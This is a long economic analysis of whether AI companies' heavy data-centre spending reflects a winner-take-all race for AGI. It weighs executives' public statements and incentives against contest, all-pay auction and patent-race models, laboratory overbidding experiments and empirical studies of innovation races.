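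Executives at the cloud companies increasingly talk about demand. In July 2026 Pichai credited the 82% growth in Google's cloud revenue to "strong demand for AI infrastructure and AI solutions" and also mentioned the backlog of orders (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Microsoft's finance chief gave a similar account in October. A company building for customers who are already waiting can justify the spending without predicting who will reach AGI.

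But some of those customers, including Anthropic, are in the race themselves. If Anthropic ordered capacity from Google because it was afraid of falling behind, then spending driven by that fear is funding Google's data centres, even if nobody at Google shares it. A company can accurately say that it is only meeting demand without explaining why the whole industry is building so much.

Some companies rent computing capacity to their rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they all expect a single winner. Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns the lab xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that SpaceX rents Anthropic capacity in two data-centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month, under an agreement that runs to May 2029. If SpaceX's leaders were sure that the first lab to reach AGI would take everything, they would be helping a competitor win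 in exchange for $15 billion a year. However, either side can cancel the agreement, so SpaceX could take the capacity back if xAI's chances improved. Amazon and Google also develop their own models while renting computers to Anthropic and owning part of it. If Anthropic won, they would share in the gains, so losing to it would hurt them less.

### What the speakers stand to gain

In most of these statements, the speaker wanted something from the audience. Anthropic wanted money in 2023, and predicting that latecomers would never catch up is a good way to get it quickly. In 2025 Zuckerberg was offering researchers pay packages worth millions of dollars, and a researcher choosing between labs would like to hear that the boss would rather buy too many chips than too few. He also had a reason to sound determined to rivals, whether or not he was, because a lab that believes Meta will spend whatever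 it takes may decide that competing isn't worth it.

Governments are another audience. Zuckerberg's essay called on the United States and its allies to build energy supplies and infrastructure faster, which would help Meta power its data centres. Anthropic's call for a conditional pause came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares, and not long after investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. Scientific American notes that such warnings can look to sceptics like a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing towards it. A company that wants investors has an interest in people thinking its product could transform the world, even dangerously.

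Executives also have a reason not to say they expect to win everything. Announcing a plan to own the AI market would give competition authorities evidence against their company. None of the statements above predicts that one firm will take nearly everything, but this is only weak evidence that nobody at these companies believes it.

Pichai was answering an analyst's doubts about spending that Alphabet had already planned. His argument may be the reason Alphabet's leaders approved the money, or it may be the best justification they could find afterwards.

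Even an executive who is sincere about the danger of waiting may be thinking mostly of the danger to himself. *The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026) compares how spending and waiting could affect a chief executive's reputation. If the executive spends heavily and demand disappoints, the company writes off some assets, but the executive can point out that everyone else did the same. If the executive waits and demand holds up, the company is short of capacity and customers, and the executive has no such excuse. Underinvesting could therefore be the greater risk for the executive, even if it isn't for the shareholders. The argument is weaker for Zuckerberg, whose voting control makes him very hard to dismiss.

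Investors' willingness to fund the labs doesn't show whether they expect one winner either. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), most large institutions are likely to buy into the AI sector as a whole. They will be able to, since SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, Anthropic has filed to do so, and OpenAI should follow in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. An investor who owns shares in every lab makes money whichever one wins, and doesn't need to decide whether there will be one winner or several.

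### Evidence written for other readers

The papers that directors see before they approve a budget would be much better evidence. A company spending because of a race would probably forecast its market share if it came first, second or fifth, and change its planned spending when its estimate of a rival's plans changed. If the papers contained only forecasts of customer demand, the race would look more like a story told to outsiders. Internal emails disclosed in lawsuits can also help, particularly if their writers had no reason at the time to expect a court to read them.

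Prospectuses are already public, and investors can sue a company over misleading statements in one, so executives have to be more careful there than on a podcast. But the fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to warn about everything. Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). One warning, that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", is about society rather than Anthropic's market share. The claim in the prospectus that Anthropic will lose to rivals without recursive self-improvement shows that the company thought investors should know of the danger, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely its leaders think that danger is.

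Facts about contracts and control, such as the price of SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic and who makes Anthropic's decisions, are harder to slant. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, through a special share that pays them nothing. But they won't choose most of the board, because a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic can appoint and remove a majority of the directors. The company must also by law weigh its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's directors could therefore approve an expensive attempt to stay ahead without believing that it would make shareholders richer, or turn down a profitable one.

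## How much will rivals spend on a prize that only one can win?

Company leaders' public statements don't make clear whether they expect a single winner. If they do expect one, economists can use a model called a contest to work out how much it would make sense for them to spend. In a contest, every rival pays for its effort, win or lose, and more effort raises its chance of winning. Lobbying, lawsuits and patent races all fit this description.

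### The Tullock contest

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard version in 1980. It works like a lottery, in which a firm that buys a quarter of the tickets has a quarter of the chance. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its chance of winning is x/(x + Y). For a prize worth V, its expected profit is V × x/(x + Y) − x. The equilibrium follows in three steps:

1. One more dollar raises the firm's chance by Y/(x + Y)². The firm keeps spending until its last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected prize, so V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1.
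2. If all n firms are alike, they all spend the same amount. Rivals then spend Y = (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1.
3. Each firm therefore spends (n − 1)V/n², and together they spend (n − 1)V/n.

Each firm wins with probability 1/n, so it expects to gain V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n².

Suppose four firms compete for a prize with a present value of $4 trillion. Each spends $0.75 trillion for a one-in-four chance worth $1 trillion, and expects to gain $0.25 trillion. Together they spend $3 trillion, so rent dissipation (the share of the prize's value that rivals spend competing for it) is 75%. One firm ends up $3.25 trillion ahead, and the other three lose $0.75 trillion each.

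| Number of firms | Each spends | Together they spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.00tn | $2.0tn | $1.00tn |
| 4 | $0.75tn | $3.0tn | $0.25tn |
| 10 | $0.36tn | $3.6tn | $0.04tn |

Only the stake, the part of the prize that the firms compete for, affects how much they spend. If they will share half of the $4 trillion equally whatever happens, they compete for the other $2 trillion and spend $1.5 trillion in total. Each then expects to gain $0.625 trillion, two and a half times as much as before.

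The formula also applies when several firms share the prize. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that x/(x + Y) can also stand for a firm's share of the prize. Four firms that divide a $4 trillion market in proportion to their spending would also spend $3 trillion in total. So a market with several survivors can produce as much spending as a winner-take-all race if market share closely follows spending.

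The five largest spenders' capital spending for 2025 to 2027 will total about $2.2 trillion if the estimates for 2026 and 2027 hold. In a Tullock contest, five equal firms would together spend that much on a prize worth about $2.8 trillion. This comparison assumes that every dollar is spent trying to win, but much of the spending serves customers who are already waiting.

### How decisive is spending?

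In the basic contest, a firm that spends twice as much as its only rival has a two-thirds chance of winning. Corchón's survey covers a more general version, which raises each firm's spending to a power r before comparing the amounts. If r is zero, winning is pure luck and no firm spends anything. If r is one half, spending twice as much gives a 59% chance. For values of r up to 1, n firms competing for a prize worth V spend r(n − 1)V/n in total, so halving r has the same effect on spending as halving the prize. Above 1, the formula holds only until the firms' expected profit falls to zero. With four firms, this happens at r = 4/3, where they spend the entire $4 trillion.

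Nobody knows the value of r for AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a lab has to quadruple its research computing power to double its pace. If a lab's odds of winning rose in proportion to its pace, r would be one half. But if luck plays little part, a lab only slightly faster than the others could win almost every time, and r would be much higher.

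In an all-pay auction, the extreme case, the highest spender is certain to win and everyone else still pays. No fixed set of budgets can last. If one firm spends $1 trillion, its rival can win by spending slightly more, and the two can outbid each other until the prize is no longer worth the price. Then one drops out, the other cuts its budget to almost nothing, and the bidding can start again.

Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, showed that n equal firms competing for a prize worth V will instead vary their spending at random. In practice, a firm's budget only has to be unpredictable to its rivals. Let F(x) be the chance that a firm spends x or less. A firm that spends x beats all its rivals with probability F(x)^(n − 1), so its expected profit is V·F(x)^(n − 1) − x. A firm will vary its spending only if every amount it might choose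 has the same expected profit. Spending nothing earns nothing, so that profit must be zero, which gives F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n − 1)). Each firm then spends V/n on average, so together the firms spend an average of V, the full value of the prize.

In an all-pay auction, firms' combined spending equals the value of the prize on average, however many compete. Two rivals for a $4 trillion prize would therefore spend an average of $4 trillion in total, compared with $2 trillion in a Tullock contest. Each rival in the auction is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $4 trillion, so half the time their combined spending exceeds the value of the prize, even though neither has made a mistake. Hillman and Samet found that firms spend less than the full prize if they dislike risk or if taking part requires a minimum outlay, as building a leading AI model does.

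The AI race seems closer to a lottery, where spending more only improves a company's odds, than to an auction, where the highest bidder wins. Meta, for example, has spent heavily and still struggled to keep up with other labs.

### Why sensible spending can be wasteful

If one of the four firms in the Tullock contest raises its spending from $0.75 trillion to $1 trillion, its chance of winning rises from 25% to about 31%, a gain worth $231 billion. The extra spending costs $250 billion, so the firm is only $19 billion worse off. The gain is entirely business stealing, because every point of probability comes from the three rivals, who together lose $231 billion.

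A firm choosing its budget counts the $231 billion as a gain, but for society it is only a transfer. If the prize will exist no matter how little the firms spend, all $3 trillion is wasted, even though each firm spent the amount that maximised its expected profit. The BIS working paper *The AI investment race* applies this reasoning to AI.

The conclusion is much weaker if spending improves the technology. Corchón also considers prizes that grow with effort. Suppose each dollar the four firms spend makes the prize 50 cents bigger. They will now spend $6 trillion, and the prize will grow to $7 trillion. That is still wasteful if nobody else benefits, since each dollar creates only 50 cents of value. But if each dollar also gives customers 75 cents of benefit they don't pay for, society gets $1.25 for every dollar spent, and the race isn't pushing spending too high. The waste in an AI race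 depends more on how much of the spending only changes who wins than on how fiercely the companies compete.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has one choice that is best whatever the other does, but when both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had. Goswami describes AI spending as a prisoner's dilemma in which heavy investment is every large firm's best choice. A contest also leaves firms worse off than joint restraint would, but each firm's best budget depends on what its rivals spend.

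Two firms might compete for $4 trillion. If one spends $0.25 trillion, the other's best reply is to spend $0.75 trillion. The best reply rises to $1 trillion if the first spends $1 trillion, then falls back to $0.75 trillion if the first spends $2.25 trillion. If the first spends $4 trillion, the other should stay out.

The two models differ on how a firm responds when a rival announces a bigger budget. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm that is already investing heavily doesn't change its spending. In a contest, it spends more if the rival had been spending little and cuts back if the rival was already spending heavily. Restraint can also have some effect in a contest. In Gan's model, when one lab slows its research, the others slow down too, but by less.

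In Briefly's *Big Tech's huge AI spend*, the hedge fund executive Tony Yoseloff calls the spending "a little bit of a prisoner's dilemma", explaining that "you have to invest in it because your peers are investing in it". But in a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would invest even if its peers didn't. A company that invests only because its peers do would stop if they stopped, which makes restraint much easier to arrange.

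Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show how the same race can be either kind of problem. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and going further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the danger is small compared with the profit from continuing, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the danger is large, each prefers to stop, but only if the other stops too.

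At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These remarks fit both a prisoner's dilemma and Fudenberg and Koh's high-danger case, because players in both prefer joint restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties, because a lab that sees its rivals stop gains by carrying on. In the high-danger case, it can be enough for each firm to see quickly and reliably that the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

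### When the firms are not alike

The $3 trillion figure assumes four equal firms with enough money and the same view of the prize. Differences between firms usually reduce total spending. Suppose one of two firms can buy computing capacity at half the other's price. By Corchón's formulas, each spends about $0.89 trillion, down from $1 trillion if they were equal, and the firm with cheaper capacity wins two-thirds of the time.

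A firm at a large enough disadvantage should spend nothing. In a Tullock contest, a firm should enter only if it values the prize at more than its rivals' combined spending, after adjusting for any difference in costs. Three equal firms competing for $4 trillion spend about $2.67 trillion in total. A fourth should stay out if its costs are at least 50% higher than theirs, or if it thinks the prize is worth $2.67 trillion or less.

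So the firms in the race tend to be those with the highest estimates of the prize's value. If the prize turns out to be worth $2.5 trillion, the three optimists will together have spent more than that, and the fourth firm will have been right to stay out. Whether their spending counts as private overinvestment depends on whether their $4 trillion estimate was reasonable at the time.

Firms can also overestimate how much their own effort affects the result, a mistake that Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) study in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*. In their model, overconfidence always attracts more entrants and can push total spending above the value of the prize. But once overconfidence is high relative to the number of players, a further increase makes them spend less, perhaps because they think a small effort will be enough to win.

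A budget limit on one firm reduces total spending only slightly. If one of the four firms can raise only $0.2 trillion, each of the others increases its spending from $0.75 trillion to about $0.85 trillion, and the total falls from $3 trillion to about $2.8 trillion. A shortage of money would reduce the total substantially only if it affected most of the rivals. The hyperscalers' growing use of debt, leases and private credit is instead loosening their budget limits.

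If entry is free, firms keep joining until the expected gain is no better than what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose each firm could make $40 billion by using its staff and money for something else. Ten firms will then enter the $4 trillion contest, because each can expect to gain exactly $40 billion. Together they spend $3.6 trillion and give up another $0.4 trillion of profit elsewhere, so the race uses up the entire prize. Entry into frontier AI is far from free, which should leave the existing firms with some expected profit.

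### A model of the race for AGI

In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) model the race as a contest in which every team might fail. They call it an all-pay contest because losers still pay, but the highest spender isn't certain to win. A team's chance of reaching AGI first is a × x/(b + x + Y), where x is its own investment and Y is its rival's. Here a is the highest chance that the team's technology allows, and b measures how difficult the research is. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning rather than its profit, as long as it expects at least to break even.

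Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to whoever builds it, b is $10 billion for both teams, and a is 80% for the stronger team and 60% for the weaker one. The stronger team breaks even when total investment reaches $70 billion ($80 billion minus $10 billion), and the weaker one at $50 billion. The stronger team therefore invests $70 billion, and the weaker team stays out because it would lose money. Naudé and Dimitri show that, with any number of teams, only those with the highest break-even point take part.

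They conclude that the number of competitors is unlikely ever to be very large. But even a race with one active competitor can be expensive. In the example, the stronger team spends $70 billion for a 70% chance of winning $100 billion, so its expected profit is zero even though it has no active rival.

The result also depends on what the stronger team wants. If it maximises profit instead, it invests less and lets the weaker team compete. With the same numbers, the stronger team invests $15 billion and has a 20% chance of winning, while the weaker team invests $35 billion and has a 35% chance. A lab that wants to be first for reasons other than money, as Zarkesh suggests of Anthropic, could therefore deter rivals that a more commercial lab would let in.

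Naudé and Dimitri also find that a second prize, for a team that builds something valuable but falls short of AGI, raises investment. In the Tullock example, sharing half the prize cut spending by half because the firms receive the shared half however little they spend. The second prize has a different effect because it is extra money, and a team has to invest to have a chance of it.

In 2018 they estimated that roughly half a dozen teams could seriously compete, and cited American machine-learning patents, which Amazon, IBM and Google dominated. That estimate still looks reasonable, but patents were a poor guide to which companies would compete. OpenAI wasn't among those three companies, and Anthropic didn't exist yet.

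### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested the Tullock contest many times with volunteers and real money. In the first such experiment, which Millner and Pratt published in 1989, pairs of people competed for $8. The theory predicts that each will spend $2, but the average was significantly higher. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 such experiments and finds significant overspending in 28. The median excess over the prediction was 72%, and in some studies the players lost money on average.

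With four players, an excess of more than a third pushes total spending above the prize. At the median rate, the four firms in the example would spend almost $5.2 trillion to win $4 trillion.

Larger groups overspend by more. In one of the experiments Sheremeta reviewed, Lim and colleagues found that groups of two players overspent by 30%, groups of four by 61% and groups of nine by 230%. Those rates imply that two players together spent about 65% of the prize, four spent about 120% and nine spent almost three times its value.

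Players' spending also depends on their budgets. In an experiment by Sheremeta, four people competed for a prize of 120 units, and the theory predicted that each would spend 22.5. Players who started with 60 units spent 29.3 on average, while those who started with 40 spent 21.0. Mistakes could explain this, since a confused player who picks a number at random will spend more if the range is wider. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, describe an inverted U across the 30 studies, in which overspending rises with players' budgets up to a point and then falls.

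Some people also seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. At the end of another experiment, Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, and more than 40% of the players still paid to compete. Those who spent more in this contest had also tended to spend more on the real prize. Some players may only have been doing what they thought the experimenter wanted.

Fear of a rival's spending is a poorer explanation for overspending, at least with two players. In the two-firm example, a firm should spend no more than $1 trillion whatever it expects its rival to do, so the rival's budget can't justify going above that level.

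Winner-take-all prizes may add to overspending. For players who care only about average earnings, the theory predicts the same spending whether they compete for a chance of the whole prize or for a share of it. Yet Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy found that people spent closer to the predicted amount when each received a share of the prize in proportion to their spending. A share shows players how much their spending earned in each round, which is hard to learn from winning or losing everything.

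The 72% figure is a poor forecast of how much AI companies will overspend. These experiments involve small sums, and a company's board has analysts, lenders and shareholders to catch its mistakes. Boards also get far less practice, since many volunteers play thirty rounds and a company may get only one attempt at AGI. The theory's predictions about what makes spending rise or fall are more reliable. A later review by Sheremeta reports that experiments support most of them, including the prediction that weaker players get discouraged and spend less.

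## Does having rivals make each firm spend more and move faster?

In a Tullock contest, the prize exists from the start, and spending affects only who wins it. In economists' models of patent races, spending also makes the invention arrive sooner, and the race ends when the first firm succeeds.

A firm in such a race chooses its hazard rate, the chance per year that it succeeds given that nobody has succeeded yet. A lab with a hazard rate of 20% a year would need five years on average if it worked alone. Two such independent labs have a combined rate of 40%, so the first success comes after two and a half years on average, and each lab has an even chance of succeeding first. If one of them doubled its rate, it would win two-thirds of the time, and the average wait would fall to 20 months.

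Gilbert concludes that rivalry generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the winner gets exclusive rights, and generally weakens it when others are free to develop the same thing. The winner of a patent race can shut everyone else out, but a lab that built AGI might not be able to, so competition may affect AI labs differently from firms in a patent race.

### Paying once, or paying until someone wins

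In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays for all its research at the start. Let V be the prize, h the firm's hazard rate, a its rivals' combined hazard rate, r the discount rate and x the cost. The firm's expected profit is

V × h/(h + a + r) − x.

If h and a are both 20% and r is 10%, the fraction is 0.4. The firm has a 50% chance of winning, but the wait reduces the value of that chance by a fifth.

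Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption. Their firm pays x every year until someone wins, so its expected profit is

(V × h − x)/(h + a + r),

minus any fixed fee for entering. A rival's success now ends the firm's costs as well as its hopes.

Suppose the prize is $1 trillion, the discount rate is 10% and there is no entry fee. Doubling the hazard rate costs four times as much, which is also what Gan assumes about the pace of AI research. A hazard rate of 20% costs $120 billion if the firm pays once, or $75 billion a year if it pays until someone wins. (These costs make the two models agree when there are two firms.) If each firm chooses the rate that maximises its expected profit, given what the others choose, the results are:

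| Number of firms | Paid once: each spends | Paid once: average wait | Paid yearly: each spends per year | Paid yearly: expected total per firm (present value) | Paid yearly: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $112bn | 5.2 years | $43bn | $171bn | 6.6 years |
| 2 | $120bn | 2.5 years | $75bn | $150bn | 2.5 years |
| 4 | $85bn | 1.5 years | $102bn | $99bn | 1.1 years |

Going from two firms to four cuts each firm's spending by 29% in Loury's model but raises its yearly spending by 35% in Lee and Wilde's.

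When firms pay once, extra rivals lower the expected return on each additional dollar a firm spends. With two firms, each at a 20% hazard rate, the last percentage point costs each firm $12 billion and adds $12 billion to its expected prize. If two more firms joined at the same rate, the last point would still cost $12 billion but add only $8.6 billion, so every firm would cut back.

When firms pay yearly, their incentive to speed up depends on how much more winning is worth than staying in the race. With two firms, staying in is worth $250 billion to each and winning is worth $1 trillion. The gain from winning is therefore $750 billion, so an extra percentage point of hazard is worth $7.5 billion a year. With four firms, staying in is worth only $127 billion, so the gain from winning rises to $873 billion and each firm speeds up.

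The models differ less than they seem to. In Lee and Wilde's model, the firms spend faster but for less time, and each firm's expected total falls from $150 billion to $99 billion. In both models, four firms together spend more than two, and the invention arrives sooner.

The first rival is also a special case. A lone firm in Loury's model spends $112 billion, less than it would with one competitor, because going slowly risks only delay. In general, a firm in the model responds to faster rivals by spending more only if its own hazard rate exceeds the sum of its rivals' hazard rates and the discount rate. That condition fits a dominant firm facing its first serious challenger better than one of several similar labs.

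### Which model fits AI?

Vickers (1985) compares these models in a doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, and combines the two kinds of cost in a single model. The firm pays a sunk cost for laboratories and equipment at the outset, and it pays researchers until someone wins. In a simplified version of the combined model, an extra rival can either raise both kinds of spending or lower both.

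Data centres are closer to the cost in Loury's model, which a firm has to pay even if a rival wins. Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Research staff are closer to the cost in Lee and Wilde's model, which a firm stops paying when a rival wins, and so is the $5 billion of capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. Which model fits spending on chips depends on how long the race lasts. A chip bought now is a one-off payment if AGI is two years away, but if AGI is ten years away, a lab will have to replace its chips at least once and can stop buying them when a rival wins.

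Gan finds that the effect of adding rivals is similarly ambiguous when labs also risk a catastrophe that would destroy everyone's prize. If the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, each lab in a larger group bears a smaller share of the danger it adds, so it races harder. If each lab instead brings a fixed danger of its own, adding labs can lead each one to devote less of its computing power to research, although the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

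### Is the faster pace worth paying for?

Speed has some value to society, so a race can be expensive without being wasteful. Loury showed that if society's benefit equals the winner's prize, then for any given number of competing firms, each spends more than is best for society. The excess comes from business stealing, as in the Tullock contest. The conclusion also holds under Lee and Wilde's cost structure.

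In the example with two firms paying once, society would do best if each spent about $50 billion instead of $120 billion, even though the average wait would rise from 2.5 years to 3.9. But this result can easily reverse, depending on how much AGI is worth to society. If it were worth $3 trillion to society and only $1 trillion to the winner, $120 billion each would be exactly right. With four firms, AGI would have to be worth about $6 trillion to society to justify their spending.

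Loury also found that free entry attracts too many firms when small research programmes are inefficient. Firms keep entering until expected profits reach zero, and each ends up smaller than the size at which research is cheapest. Fewer, larger programmes would be better for society. Lee and Wilde found that when firms pay for research yearly, they instead end up larger than the lowest-cost size.

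Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz compared a market with free entry to a planner who chooses the number of research programmes and the size of each. As Vickers summarises their 1980 paper, firms choose the same programme size as the planner if each ignores its own effect on the industry's total research. If they take that effect into account, their programmes are too small. The market may have more or fewer firms than the planner would choose.

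All these results assume that firms succeed or fail independently of one another. AI labs use similar chips and training methods, so an obstacle that stops one may stop them all. In that case, a second lab adds less to the chance of success than it does in the models, and more of its spending duplicates the first lab's.

### Would Alphabet race harder than OpenAI?

The discussion so far has assumed that all the firms are alike. But Alphabet already has a very profitable business that AI might replace, while OpenAI has much less to lose. Gilbert and Newbery's model implies that an incumbent in Alphabet's position will outspend a newcomer to keep its monopoly. The model treats the race as an auction in which the higher bidder is certain to get the technology.

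Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that the timing of success is uncertain. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until some firm wins, so moving faster ends those profits sooner. The newcomer has no such reason to delay because it has no old profits to lose.

The same numbers can illustrate both arguments. Suppose two firms spend money each year competing for a $1 trillion prize. The incumbent's old business earns $50 billion a year until either firm succeeds, when the new technology makes that business worthless. The incumbent spends $55 billion a year and the newcomer $72 billion, so the incumbent wins only 47% of the time.

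Now suppose that if the newcomer wins, the two firms would compete, leaving the incumbent with a business worth $200 billion and the newcomer with one worth $600 billion. If the incumbent wins, it would still get $1 trillion. The incumbent therefore has $800 billion at stake and the newcomer $600 billion. In this case, the incumbent spends $35 billion a year and the newcomer $30 billion. Gilbert and Newbery's argument is therefore strongest when the old and new products would compete, and Reinganum's is strongest when the old product would become obsolete whoever wins.

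Vickers thinks uncertainty explains only part of the disagreement. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent commits before the newcomer does, whereas in Reinganum's the firms choose at the same time. A real company can revise its budget every quarter, so neither assumption fits very well.

Both situations could apply to Alphabet at different times. In the near future, an AI assistant from Google could protect its search advertising, while one from OpenAI would take customers away, so Alphabet has a strong reason to match each new version of ChatGPT. But AGI might make today's search business obsolete even if Google were the one to build it. In that case, by Reinganum's argument, Alphabet has less reason than OpenAI to hurry.

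But slowing down protects Search only if it delays the date, and Alphabet has several rivals. The more rivals there are, the less Alphabet can gain by holding back. In the example where the old business is doomed, the average wait with one newcomer is 2.7 years. If the incumbent stopped and the newcomer carried on at the same pace, the wait would lengthen to 5.1 years. With three such newcomers, the wait would lengthen only from 1.3 years to 1.7 if the incumbent stopped.

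Having several rivals also weakens Gilbert and Newbery's argument, because an incumbent has to block every way into its market while a newcomer needs only one. Vickers shows that in a standard model where firms compete by choosing how much to sell, blocking entry is already unprofitable when there are two equally good ways in.

The argument also doesn't carry over easily to a market with several incumbents, such as cloud computing. In the same standard model, if a monopolist would earn 100, two firms would earn 44 each and three would earn 25 each. A monopolist would lose 56 if a newcomer entered, and the newcomer would gain 44, so the monopolist would pay more to keep the newcomer out than the newcomer would pay to enter. With two incumbents, each would lose 19 and the newcomer would gain 25. Neither incumbent would outbid the newcomer on its own, and each would prefer the other to pay.

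In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capex was $51.4 billion, while OpenAI's costs on its adjusted measure came to about $21 billion. The gap is consistent with Gilbert and Newbery's argument that an incumbent has a stronger motive to spend, but it could also arise because Alphabet has far more cash and builds for cloud customers, including Anthropic.

### When someone pulls ahead

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, a firm that has spent ten years on research is no closer to success than one that started yesterday on the same budget. Because no firm can be ahead, Vickers says these aren't, properly speaking, models of races.

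*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert and two co-authors, examines races in which past work counts toward winning. In its simplest model, all firms learn at the same speed and there is room for only one to make a profit. A late starter can still win by luck, but it can never overtake the leader in knowledge. Both firms know that the follower will have to quit eventually, so it quits at once, even if the leader's head start is tiny.

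Followers have more reason to stay in the race if they can overtake the leader, either through a breakthrough or by working faster before the leader notices. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, firms have a fixed number of steps to complete and see one another's progress only after a delay. In each period, a firm can take no steps, one step, or two steps, and taking two costs more than twice as much as taking one.

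Suppose two firms are each four steps from a $100 billion prize. In each period, a firm can take one step for $5 billion or sprint two steps for $15 billion. Both firms sprint, and each spends $30 billion over two periods for an even chance of winning. A lone firm would have taken one step at a time, spending $20 billion over four periods. Rivalry triples total spending to $60 billion and halves the time.

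If the leader has three steps left and the follower four, the follower gives up 89% of the time and otherwise sprints. The leader sprints 57% of the time, because a rival that expected it to go slowly would try to catch up. Once the gap reaches two steps, the follower always gives up and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. A bigger prize would make level firms start sprinting further from the finish, but a firm two steps behind would still give up.

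Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In their model, who wins depends on each firm's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it makes progress. A company with a slightly worse AI model but much cheaper funding could therefore be the favourite.

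With more luck in the race, followers slow down rather than quit. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Vickers' thesis solves an example with three stages, in which the first firm to complete them all wins. The table gives a firm's effort, measured as a multiple of the prize:

| Stages the firm has left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
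|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

Firms try hardest when they are tied with one stage left. Because cost rises with the square of effort, a firm in that position spends about 15 times as fast as one that also has one stage left but whose rival is two stages behind. A firm with one stage left beats a rival with two left about 80% of the time.

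If the leading labs are close, these models predict the kind of heavy spending now taking place. They also predict that spending will fall once one lab has a clear lead. Secrecy would keep followers in the race for longer, because they wouldn't know how far behind they were. If a lab achieved recursive self-improvement and others could see it, some of them should give up under these models. A company that expects this has a reason to spend most heavily just before it happens.

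AI companies may instead be running a series of races, one for each generation of models. Vickers asks whether the same firm would keep winning these races. If competition for customers is fierce, a firm with a small technical advantage captures most of the profit, and the leader has the stronger incentive to win again. If competition is gentler, the firm that is behind may gain more from the next improvement, so the lead changes hands. Price wars between AI labs could therefore leave one of them increasingly dominant.

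### Evidence from real races

Researchers have tested these ideas in other industries, where they can count projects and see who finished first. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson used internal data on individual research programmes at 10 large drug companies for *Racing to Invest?*. A drug patent is about as close to a winner-take-all prize as business offers. If the companies were racing, their spending on the same kind of drug should rise and fall together, even after allowing for scientific advances that made that kind of drug more promising to everyone. Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between the companies' spending.

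That counts against the simple idea that companies spend because their rivals do, but it is weaker evidence against the more careful models. In Loury's model, firms cut spending when rivals join, while in Lee and Wilde's they raise it. In a race with stages, the response depends on who is ahead. If all these reactions occurred among the 10 companies, they could cancel out and leave little correlation overall.

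In a 1997 study, Josh Lerner tested whether a disk drive manufacturer's position relative to its rivals affected its innovation. He followed manufacturers from 1971 to 1988 and used storage density, a clear measure of who is leading, to compare them. Firms behind the leader were more likely to improve their drives than the leader was. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites this study and two others, by Khanna and by Czarnitzki and Kraft, as evidence that challengers try to catch up and that defending a position weakens the incentive to innovate.

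These findings fit Reinganum's argument better than Gilbert and Newbery's, and they don't fit the prediction that the leader tries harder. But disk-drive makers competed over many product generations, so a firm that lost one round could still win the next. A lab that expected the race for AGI to have only one round would have less reason to keep competing after falling behind. Firms that fell too far behind to catch up may also have left the industry, which would make the remaining followers look more determined than followers in general.

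In *Does Winning a Patent Race Lead to More Follow-On Innovation?* (2020), Neil Thompson and Jeffrey Kuhn searched patent records for races, meaning cases in which different inventors applied to patent the same thing at nearly the same time and the earlier application blocked the later one. They found that such races were common, particularly in information technology, and that the winners went on to do significantly more related innovation than the losers. This supports the idea that a narrow win can have lasting effects, but the study doesn't measure whether having a rival made either side spend more.

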